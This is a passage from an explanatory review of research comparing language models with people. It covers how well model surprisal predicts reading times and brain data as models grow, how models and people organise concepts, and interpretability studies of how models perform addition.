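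Models within a family were trained on the same text, so this decline comes from the number of parameters, not the data. The effect of data is less clear. OPT models were trained on about 180 billion tokens and GPT-2 models on about 15 billion, yet OPT models fitted reading times better than GPT-2 models of the same size. GPT-Neo models were trained on 247 billion tokens and did no better than OPT. Within a single training run, however, more data eventually lowers the fit, as it did for Pythia models.

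*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) shows that larger models predict reading times worse even when their training data excluded the test texts. This rules out the explanation that large models had memorised those texts, some of which are freely available online.

### Rare words

Oh and Schuler looked for the words whose reading times the larger models predicted worst. People spent longer on nouns, adjectives and names than the regressions predicted, and the gap grew with model size. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, linked this to word frequency. They sorted the words in each of four datasets into fifths by frequency. In all four, predictions worsened most with model size in the rarest fifth, where larger models gave words much lower surprisal than smaller models did.

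Suppose a story about a voyage mentions a sextant. A small model gives "sextant" a probability of 1/1,000, or about 10 bits of surprisal. A large model draws more on the earlier nautical details and gives it 1/16, or 4 bits. Readers slow down by 40 milliseconds at the word. A regression that adds 4 milliseconds per bit predicts a slowdown of 40 milliseconds from the small model's surprisal but only 16 from the large model's.

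The regression could add 10 milliseconds per bit for the large model instead. That rate gets "sextant" right but overestimates the delay for common words. If "and" has 2 bits of surprisal in both models and slows readers by 8 milliseconds, the new rate predicts 20. A higher rate would make up for lower surprisal if surprisal fell by the same proportion for every word, but it falls much more for rare words. In real data, Oh and colleagues found that regressions using larger models increasingly underestimated reading times for rare words and overestimated them for common ones.

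Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens to find out how large models predict rare words so well. Surprisal rose in every Pythia model, but more in the larger ones, so they must have relied more on distant context. Larger models also learned stronger associations between words close together.

Much of this concerns what a model has learned rather than how it works. A sailor would probably find "sextant" less surprising than other readers do, without using a different algorithm to read. If large models fit poorly only because they have learned more than an ordinary reader, the poor fit shows that their predictions differ from the reader's, but not that they produce them in a different way. Their reliance on distant context is stronger evidence of a different mechanism, since people can't remember a whole story word for word. Restricting a model's context often improves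 its fit, although *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that giving a model a memory that fades like a person's made the fit worse.

### Instruction tuning and brain scans

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested whether instruction tuning makes a model's surprisal more like a reader's. Seven of their 26 models were instruction-tuned. Tuning had no consistent direct effect. Surprisal from the Falcon models fitted reading times better after tuning, GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3, and the results for LLaMA-2 were mixed.

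But tuning also made most of the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and among base models the worse predictors fit reading times better. In 32 of 34 comparisons, which covered surprisal and two related measures, the tuned models nevertheless fit reading times less well than expected from the trend for base models of the same accuracy. The tuned LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters predicted the ten stories about as accurately as a base OPT model with 2.7 billion, but its surprisal improved the fit to reading times only about 60% as much.

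Even with prompts, tuned models predicted reading times worse than small base models did. The most useful prompts reflected the theory that readers settle for a rough, "good-enough" interpretation of a sentence. The result is not very surprising, since a tuned model's probabilities reflect which words would make a good reply, and the people in these experiments were reading stories and newspapers.

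Surprisal from larger models also predicts brain recordings less well. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models on two fMRI datasets, one from 78 people listening to stories and a smaller one from people reading short passages. They found the decline in both datasets, but it was less regular than for reading times, and in the smaller dataset it was no longer significant when they averaged the recordings across people.

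Larger models can have better brain scores even when their surprisal predicts reading times worse. Brain scores come from an encoding model, which can give little or no weight to activations that don't help predict brain activity, while surprisal is a single number computed from the model's final prediction.

The same contrast appears in reading times. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) used all of a layer's activations to predict reading times, and larger models did better on two of three datasets. As with brain scores, much of this improvement came from larger models having more activations, and the trend reversed once Lin and colleagues subtracted what untrained models could predict. On most of their reading and brain datasets, training added nothing once models reached a few billion parameters. However, their reading-time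 regressions controlled for a word's position in the sentence but not for its length or frequency. Even an untrained model's activations depend on which word it is given, so trained and untrained models may both have been predicting mostly the effects of length and frequency.

### Simple word statistics

A more radical explanation is that readers' eye movements depend mainly on simple statistics, which large models' predictions depart from as the models improve. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in a large collection of text. A unigram model uses only the word's own frequency, a bigram model adds one previous word, and a trigram model adds two. In "She stirred her coffee with a", a bigram model predicts the next word from "a" alone, so it cannot identify "spoon" as likely.

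*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) bases this proposal on timing. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eye movement to the next one takes over 100 milliseconds to prepare. Michaelov and Levy estimate that the brain starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after the eyes first landed on the previous one. At that point it is still retrieving the previous word's meaning and has not yet combined it with the rest of the sentence. Predictions that affect eye movements this early would have to rely on incomplete information about the context, and word pairs are a good candidate for that information.

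Michaelov and Levy first calculated n-gram surprisal from collections of up to trillions of tokens. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with reading times, and longer n-grams correlated less well. They then took three families of language models at many points in training and measured how closely each model's surprisal followed n-gram surprisal, and how closely it followed reading times. The two measures rose and fell together. For the Pythia models, using bigram surprisal and gaze durations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.99 on one dataset and 0.97 on another.

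Any two measures that rise early in training and then fall will correlate, so these high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Michaelov and Levy also used simple correlations with reading time instead of measuring improvement over word length and frequency, so some of the agreement may come from frequency alone. It can't all come from frequency, because unigram surprisal gave a correlation of only 0.38 on the second dataset. Michaelov and Levy accept that n-grams don't explain all of reading, since people also use distant context, but they suspect that this context has little measurable effect in ordinary text, which writers try to make easy to follow.

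### A test in Chinese

Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested both the decline and the n-gram explanation on Mandarin Chinese in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026). They trained five models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows the average gain, late in training, in predicting the total time people spent on each word. The gains depend on the size of each dataset, so they are comparable only within a row.

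| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted reading times better for the novel and worse for the encyclopedia-style passages, while a medium-sized model did best on the news reports. So larger models don't always predict reading times worse. Genre might matter, but the study included only one novel, and Oh and colleagues found the usual decline among English readers of an Agatha Christie detective story.

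The Chinese results also weaken the n-gram explanation. During training, the correlation between the largest model's surprisal and trigram surprisal fell by 0.19 on both the novel and the news reports. But the model lost only 3% of its best fit to reading times on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports. Moving away from n-gram statistics evidently doesn't always harm the fit. However, the n-gram counts came from Wikipedia, which may not represent the language of a detective novel well.

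### A closer fit inside the model

All the surprisal values so far came from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, their 2025 paper, that this made large models look less human than they are. They used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer:

*p*ₗ = softmax(norm(*h*ₗ) *W*)

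Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations after layer *l*, and "norm" rescales them as the model does after its last layer. *W* is the model's usual output matrix, which the logit lens applies to the rescaled activations, skipping the layers after *l*.

Training adapts *W* to the last layer only, so the lens may distort what an early layer represents. The tuned lens reduces this problem by first applying an extra linear step to the activations, trained separately for each layer to bring that layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Neither lens is trained on human data.

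Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 21 of their models and the tuned lens to 14, and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. Two of these sets came from experiments on the same ten stories, one using self-paced reading and the other using the Maze task, in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. The table gives the average gain at different depths with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000.

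| Part of the model | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of layers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Early layers fit self-paced reading times more than three times as well as the last layers, while the last layers fit Maze times better. Kuribayashi and colleagues explain this by how much of a word's processing each task captures. In self-paced reading, people can press the button before they have fully processed a word, and some of the effort spills over onto the next. In the Maze task, they must work out how a word fits the sentence before choosing it. Gaze durations mostly resembled self-paced reading.

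Kuribayashi and colleagues then compared models using each model's best layer instead of its last. On most datasets, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones. The improvement over the last layer was greatest for long and infrequent words, which large models predict too well. They conclude that a large model contains a smaller, more human-like one.

One exception was the Maze task with the ten stories, where larger models did worse even at their best layer. In a separate test of multilingual models on 13 languages, larger models still fit the data worse in several languages. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that multilingual models may process other languages partly through English, which would distort the predictions of their middle layers.

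### Choosing among the layers

Riccio and Maturo point out that the 2025 study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and then scored that layer on the same data. Larger models usually have more layers, so they had more chances to score well by luck.

Luck is unlikely to explain why inner layers beat the last one. In the models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the layers had a larger gain than any last layer in the same family. The share was lower with the tuned lens, and below half for some models. Neighbouring layers also make similar predictions, so a model with 64 layers has far fewer than 64 independent chances to beat the last layer by luck. The upward trend with size is less certain, because even a modest advantage for deeper models could produce it. Researchers could check this by choosing each model's layer on one set of texts and comparing model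 sizes on another.

Riccio and Maturo did choose layers on separate texts, but they used the best layer as a control while testing something else. They wanted to know whether people spend longer on words that a model takes more layers to predict. For each word, they calculated a "resolution depth":

resolution depth = sum of (depth of each step × change in surprisal) / sum of the changes

Depth runs from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top, and increases and decreases in surprisal both count as positive changes. In a model with four layers, two words might both go from 12 bits of surprisal to 4. The first word's surprisal drops by 6, 1, 1 and 0 bits at successive layers, and the second's by 0, 1, 1 and 6. The midpoints of the four steps are at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Averaging these midpoints, weighted by the size of each drop, gives resolution depths of about 0.22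 for the first word and 0.78 for the second. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both words if they are equally long and equally frequent.

People read late-resolving words, and the words right after them, slightly more slowly than equally surprising words that resolved early. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the effect, and untrained networks didn't show it. Because this result concerns how the computation unfolds across layers, it is closer to evidence about an algorithm than a good fit at one layer is. However, resolution depth improved predictions of reading times by only about 2% as much as surprisal did, and for GPT-2 and Pythia the improvement depended on a single dataset each. The result also doesn't clearly favour large models, since the largest Pythia model was one of three that showed no significant effect on their own. Riccio and Maturo add that readers'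 expectations may lie somewhere between the predictions of different layers, in which case resolution depth helps to estimate a word's probability but isn't evidence of how many steps readers take.

### Are the early layers just counting word pairs?

Another analysis in the 2025 paper found that the earlier a layer came in the model, the more its surprisal resembled that of a bigram model, which is little more than a table of word pairs. Surprisal from later layers was closer to that of the largest OPT model. Kuribayashi and colleagues see the early layers' limited use of context as human-like, because people have limited working memory. But if early layers fit reading times because they approximate a bigram model, the match shows that large models learn simple statistics on the way to better predictions. Small models learn these statistics too, so scaling would not make models more like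 people in this respect.

The regressions in the 2025 paper controlled for word length and frequency but not for bigram surprisal. Adding that control would show how much of the early layers' advantage remains.

Tsipidi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They predicted English reading times from all of a layer's activations and found that early layers did better than surprisal on first fixations and gaze durations. They attribute this to the early layers' information about individual words and local structure. Surprisal did better on total reading time, which includes any rereading. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures often did as well as the activations or better.

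Word pairs can't explain everything, though. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers stumble at "fell" because they took "raced" to be the main verb. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that are hard in this way. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), it found that deeper layers captured the difficulty better, while shallower ones were better for ordinary reading. This supports the idea that different layers correspond to different demands on the reader. But Oh and Schuler cite earlier work in which surprisal from neural models severely underestimated how much such sentences slow people down, so even the deeper layers may capture the difficulty poorly.

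### Containing a human-like stage

Even if early layers match readers for reasons that go beyond word pairs, a model can contain a human-like stage without working in a human-like way. A chess program might first select the move a beginner would make and then replace it after a deeper search, so the program wouldn't play like a beginner. Similarly, a large model's early layers may produce roughly the predictions a reader would make, while the later layers replace them with ones no reader could make.

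The best answer to this objection is that earlier studies compared a model's final layer with a human measure taken partway through processing. A reader's eyes move on before the brain has finished with a word, so early layers should match reading times and later layers should match slower responses. On this view, the later layers are also human-like, but reading times are taken too early to show it.

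Measures of slower responses only partly support this idea. One is the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Later layers usually predict the N400 better than early ones, and Michaelov and Levy cite recent work in which more powerful models predicted it better. But when Kuribayashi and colleagues added other measures, including a later brain response called the P600 and the time people spend returning to a word, they could not confirm that slower responses match later layers. In the Maze results on the ten stories, the last layers fit best, as the idea predicts, but they fit worse in larger models.

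## Whether larger models organise concepts as people do

Reading times measure how hard a word is to process, so psychologists study meaning by looking at how people organise concepts. Most people think pasta is more like noodles than like roses, and that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Researchers can check whether a model's concepts are organised the same way. When they ask commercial models to rate words, the ratings from newer and larger models are closer to people's than those from older models, though not on every feature. Size matters much less when researchers compare many open-weight models or look directly at activations.

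### Comparing distances between concepts

Researchers usually use representational similarity analysis to compare how models and people organise concepts. They collect human ratings of a set of items, or judgements of how similar the items are, and calculate the distance between every pair. They do the same for a model, using its ratings or activations, and correlate the two lists of distances. Tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis compare models with each other in a similar way. Unlike a brain score, the basic method fits no weights, so activations with no human counterpart can lower the correlation.

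Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, explain the method with pasta, noodles and roses. In an invented version, people and a model rate how strongly each item is associated with taste and smell, from 0 to 5:

| Item | Taste (people) | Smell (people) | Taste (model) | Smell (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
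| Pasta | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Noodles | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Roses | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The distance between two items is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In the human ratings, pasta and roses differ by 4 on taste and 3 on smell, so their distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. All the distances are:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 1.4 |
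| Noodles and roses | 5.7 | 3.2 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the distances, and is 1 if the orders are identical. Here it is 0.5, because the model puts pasta closer to roses than to noodles. Yet the model ranks the three items exactly as people do on both taste and smell. A model can therefore agree with people on every feature and still organise the concepts differently. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in real models. Their judgements of sentences correlated fairly strongly with people's, but the similarity structure of those judgements matched much less well.

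Two random orderings of three distances agree one time in six. Real studies use many more items, and 100 items give 4,950 pairwise distances.

### Ten features of meaning

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (June 2026) tested whether larger models come closer to people on some aspects of meaning than on others. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models rated 766 nouns and verbs, one at a time and without context, on ten features: perception, movement, space, time, social content, animacy (how far a word relates to living beings), emotion, attention, causality and drive (motivation). In order of estimated size, the models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

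Ratings from models later in this order correlated better with people's ratings on every feature except emotion and animacy. The study also compared how the ten features relate to one another, treating two features as close if the same words score high on both. These relationships also became more human-like in later models, although a model's position in the order explained only 16% of the variation. The most distinct feature was space in the human ratings and animacy in the models' ratings.

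Models' ratings of emotion may have had little room to improve. Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 rated how positive or negative English words are, its ratings already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. GPT-4 raised this only to 0.93.

The June 2026 study also compared the ratings with brain activity. The 766 words came from eight stories told by one speaker during magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Another 22 people had the same kind of scan while listening to the stories. For each feature, one regression predicted the speaker's brain activity from the ratings of the words, and a second used that predicted activity to predict the listeners' activity. The researchers counted only what the ratings added to predictions from the sound of the speech, so the result estimates how much of the activity shared by speaker and listener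 relates to a feature such as emotion.

With all ten features combined, every model's ratings predicted the shared brain activity about as well as human ratings did. However, individual features contributed to the predictions in different brain regions than they did with human ratings, though this pattern became more human-like along the order of models. Animacy remained furthest from its position in the human pattern.

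To find out whether the models' ratings captured the same shared activity as people's, the researchers calculated an overlap:

overlap = variance explained by human ratings / variance explained by human ratings plus one model feature

If human ratings explain 8% of the variance and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 10%, the overlap is 0.8, because only the model's ratings explain the remaining fifth of the explained variance. Overlap increased across the ordered models for every feature except emotion and causality, and was lowest for emotion.

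The overlap is an imperfect measure of convergence, because ratings unrelated to brain activity would also add nothing to the human ratings and score close to 1. GPT-3.5's animacy ratings, for example, added nothing to the human ones, even though animacy was the most divergent feature overall. The distances between patterns are therefore better evidence about animacy than the overlap.

The researchers suggest that emotion, animacy and social meaning depend on bodily and social experience that text only partly records. That would explain why adding more text or parameters helps less with these concepts, but the study can't separate the effect of size from other causes, because the models also differ in training data and post-training. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the size ranking relies on outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 was the second smallest by estimated size, yet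 it and GPT-4.1 had the highest overlap. In the comparison of ratings, the other four models were all significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, so much of the trend may be a difference between one old model and the rest.

### Senses and movement

Xu and colleagues tested the role of bodily experience more directly. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features and compared the answers with two large surveys of human ratings. They then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other, which is close to the standard that Feather and colleagues proposed for brain recordings. The table shows on how many features they found no evidence that a model fell short:

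| Type of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor, such as how exciting a word is (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory, such as smell (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Distances between words gave a similar result, matching people's best on the first group of features and considerably less well on movement.

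GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but size may not be the reason. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and its gains were largest on features that people associate with vision. The strength of this association accounted for about 70% of the variation in gains between features, and for 26% when they compared Gemini, which had also learned from images, with the text-only PaLM.

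This suggests that the kind of training data matters, but Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images are evidently not needed to reach that level. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains, since people constantly describe what they see and feel. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensory and motor ratings, so at least part of the gap can close without giving a model a body.

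A model's ratings also may not reflect how it organises a concept when it isn't asked for ratings. When Xu and colleagues asked models how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly "human beings" experience it. A model may answer that question well by drawing on what people say about flowers, for example.

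### Robins, penguins and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using activations. It studied more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and compared them with people's judgements in classic experiments from the 1970s of how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as furniture or birds. Shani and colleagues grouped the items by how similar their activations were in each model, then measured how well the groups matched the human categories, using a score where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match.

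At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Older methods that ignore context, such as GloVe, did about as well as modern language models.

The models did worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. Shani and colleagues compared each item's activations with its category's, to see whether a typical bird such as "robin" was closer to "bird" than less typical birds were. The correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most next-token models, whatever their size. These figures come from the models' input layers, before any context has been added. The missing context doesn't fully explain the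 low correlations, though, because the layers that best separated categories matched human typicality even less well.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and detail, which they measure with this score:

score = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits an item's group gives about the item's identity. If eight items form two groups of four, learning an item's group halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit. Four groups of two give 2 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets how much spread counts towards the score. A low score means that a few groups capture most of the similarities.

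The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep details that are statistically inefficient but useful for flexible reasoning. However, k-means, the procedure that formed the models' groups, is designed to minimise the spread within groups. This gives them a built-in advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes, so the low scores may be due as much to k-means as to the models. The finding on typicality doesn't have this weakness.

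Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through training on about 2.5 trillion tokens. As with brain scores, most of the gain from training data came early, with the model reaching 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training.

### What vision models add

Vision models are more useful than language models for finding out what besides size makes concepts human-like, because their training tasks and data vary more. Most language models learn the same task from similar text. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision models with people's choices in an odd-one-out task. People saw pictures of three objects and picked the one least like the other two. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's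 choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. The highest possible score is about 67%, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

The number of parameters made no difference to how well a network matched people, and accuracy at classifying images made little, with a correlation of only 0.10. The training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as accuracy at naming the object in a picture) made more difference. Networks of the same design differed substantially when trained with different objectives, while networks of different designs scored about the same when trained with the same objective.

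Training data also affected how closely networks matched people. Muttenthaler and colleagues reweighted each network's activations to fit human choices, then tested the result on new pictures. Networks trained on captioned images, or on one especially large collection, matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, more than those trained on the standard ImageNet collection. But results differed little among these collections, which ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind would probably not close the remaining gap.

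*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predicted the choices people made as they learned from images, and found that larger models predicted those choices better.

If language models resemble vision models in this respect, changing their training objective should affect their concepts more than adding parameters does. BERT's results fit this prediction. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) also supports it. The paper trained models to predict concepts rather than exact tokens and found that their judgements of sentence similarity moved closer to people's.

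In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models organise concepts more as people do, using 77 open-weight models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "is a lion more like a banjo or a car?" and used the answers to map how similar it judged 128 objects to be to one another. Instruction-tuned models produced significantly more human-like maps than base models, while the number of parameters had little influence.

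Both findings may have other explanations. The analysis also included the widths of several parts of the network, and some of these widths were among the best predictors. Wider networks have more parameters, so width may have accounted for part of the effect of size. A base model may also have human-like concepts but give unreliable answers, which would distort the layout reconstructed from them. Instruction tuning could then improve the answers without changing the concepts much.

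### Same distances, different steps

How a model reaches its answer can even reverse the apparent effect of size. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, gave the odd-one-out task to three Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text. Each model answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how often they matched people's choices:

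| Parameters | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |

The largest model was the least human-like when it answered immediately and the most human-like when it reasoned first. It has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But each model had the same parameters in both conditions, so the large differences between conditions come from how the model got from the pictures to an answer. Similarity judgements therefore reflect the steps a system takes as well as the concepts it starts with.

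E and colleagues also argue that a model can make the same choice as a person for a different reason. When they told the smallest model which feature best accounted for the human choice, its agreement with people fell from 53% to 49%, so being given the human criterion was evidently not enough for the model to apply it as people do.

Even if the distances between objects were the same in a model as in people, the two could still classify objects by different steps. Suppose two systems accurately store the widths of three cups (7, 8 and 15 centimetres) and three bowls (12, 13 and 14 centimetres), so the distances between objects are the same in both. One system classifies a new object by whether its width is closer to the average for cups, 10 centimetres, or for bowls, 13 centimetres. The other gives it the label of the stored object closest in width. The first would classify a 16-centimetre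 object as a bowl, and the second would classify it as a cup because the closest stored object is the 15-centimetre cup.

Psychologists have proposed both procedures for people, in prototype and exemplar theories. Shani and colleagues don't try to choose between them, and couldn't do so from a correlation between distances. Researchers would have to test objects for which the two procedures give different results, or change a remembered example inside the model and see whether the model's answer changes.

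## What models compute inside, compared with people

Two systems can store the same distances between concepts and still reach their answers by different steps. The most direct way to find a model's steps is to change something inside it and see whether its answer changes. In arithmetic, the steps found this way look only partly human. In grammar and memory, they look closer to theories of how people do these tasks, but few studies have checked whether the resemblance grows with model size.

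### Copying an activation into another run

The standard method is activation patching, a form of causal intervention. Suppose a model answers "36 + 57 =" with 93 and "21 + 57 =" with 78. A researcher runs the model on the first problem and saves the activations at the token "36" after the tenth layer, then runs it on the second problem with the activations at "21" replaced by the saved ones. If the answer changes from 78 to 93, those activations carry the information about the first number that the rest of the model uses. If it stays at 78, the information is somewhere else or has already moved to another token.

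Even a patch that doesn't change the answer may make 93 more likely, so researchers usually measure the change in its score (the number that softmax turns into a probability):

effect = score of 93 with the patch − score of 93 without it

Researchers average the effect of patching over many pairs of problems and repeat the measurement at different layers and tokens to map where the information is at each stage. They can also patch smaller parts of a layer, such as the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, or the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The smallest set of heads and MLPs that can do a task by itself is called a circuit.

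To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model, for example by replacing its activations with their averages over many problems. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a circuit in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that kept 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic under this test. A circuit that can do the task may still leave out parts that the full model uses, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

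Researchers can also use patching to test a theory. They calculate what the activations should be if the theory is right, insert those instead of activations copied from a real run, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

### Adding with dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this with three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the activations for a number *a* are approximately:

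activations = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The nine quantities in the brackets are *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each value of *T*. *C* is a table of weights that is the same for every number.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial. On the dial with ten positions, 36 and 56 are both at 6. The dial with two positions separates odd numbers from even ones, and the dial with 100 positions goes round once every hundred numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

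The model adds two numbers by turning these dials. For 36 + 57, the hand on the ten-position dial starts at 6 and moves 7 places, past the top, to 3. On the hundred-position dial, it moves from 36 to 93. Nothing is carried from one dial to another. Other researchers had earlier proposed this method, called the Clock algorithm, for tiny networks that learned only one kind of arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a 2021 model with 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. Patching in a calculated helix for the first number raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. A smooth curve with the same number of terms but no repeating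 components raised it by only 3.1. Helices fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect.

One step is still missing. The hand positions for a sum follow from a standard identity:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs calculate something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, and that model may use other methods too. It was the most accurate of the three models, getting 98% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J.

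The column adder and the estimating adder from the first section should make different mistakes, and GPT-J's are the kind expected from the estimating adder. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. If it were dropping carries, the answers that were ten too low should have come mainly from problems with a carry, but they were no more common there. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors of ten to the dials, because numbers ten apart share a position on three of the four dials and so all get high scores.

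### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They looked at individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, and found that most of the important ones follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but their combined effect can. For example, 158 is the only whole number between 150 and 180 that is also between 140 and 165 and ends in 8.

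Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic, and that 91% of these matched a rule they could describe. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. For a given problem, disabling neurons for relevant rules hurt accuracy far more than disabling the same number for irrelevant rules. The researchers concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

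The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. A neuron that activates for even numbers could be responding to the two-position dial, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls in waves that match the dials. However, Nikankin and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that similar waves found by other researchers are only part of a more complex mechanism.

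The difference matters most for unfamiliar problems, since a general algorithm, unlike a bag of rules, should work for numbers of any length. Neither study tested this, because both used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which hints that its method is not fully general, since column addition needs no such change. Models that read numbers digit by digit, as people do when adding on paper, may also add differently.

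### Claude's carried one

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, in a study published in its research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influence which others.

They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This is very close to the estimating adder's method.

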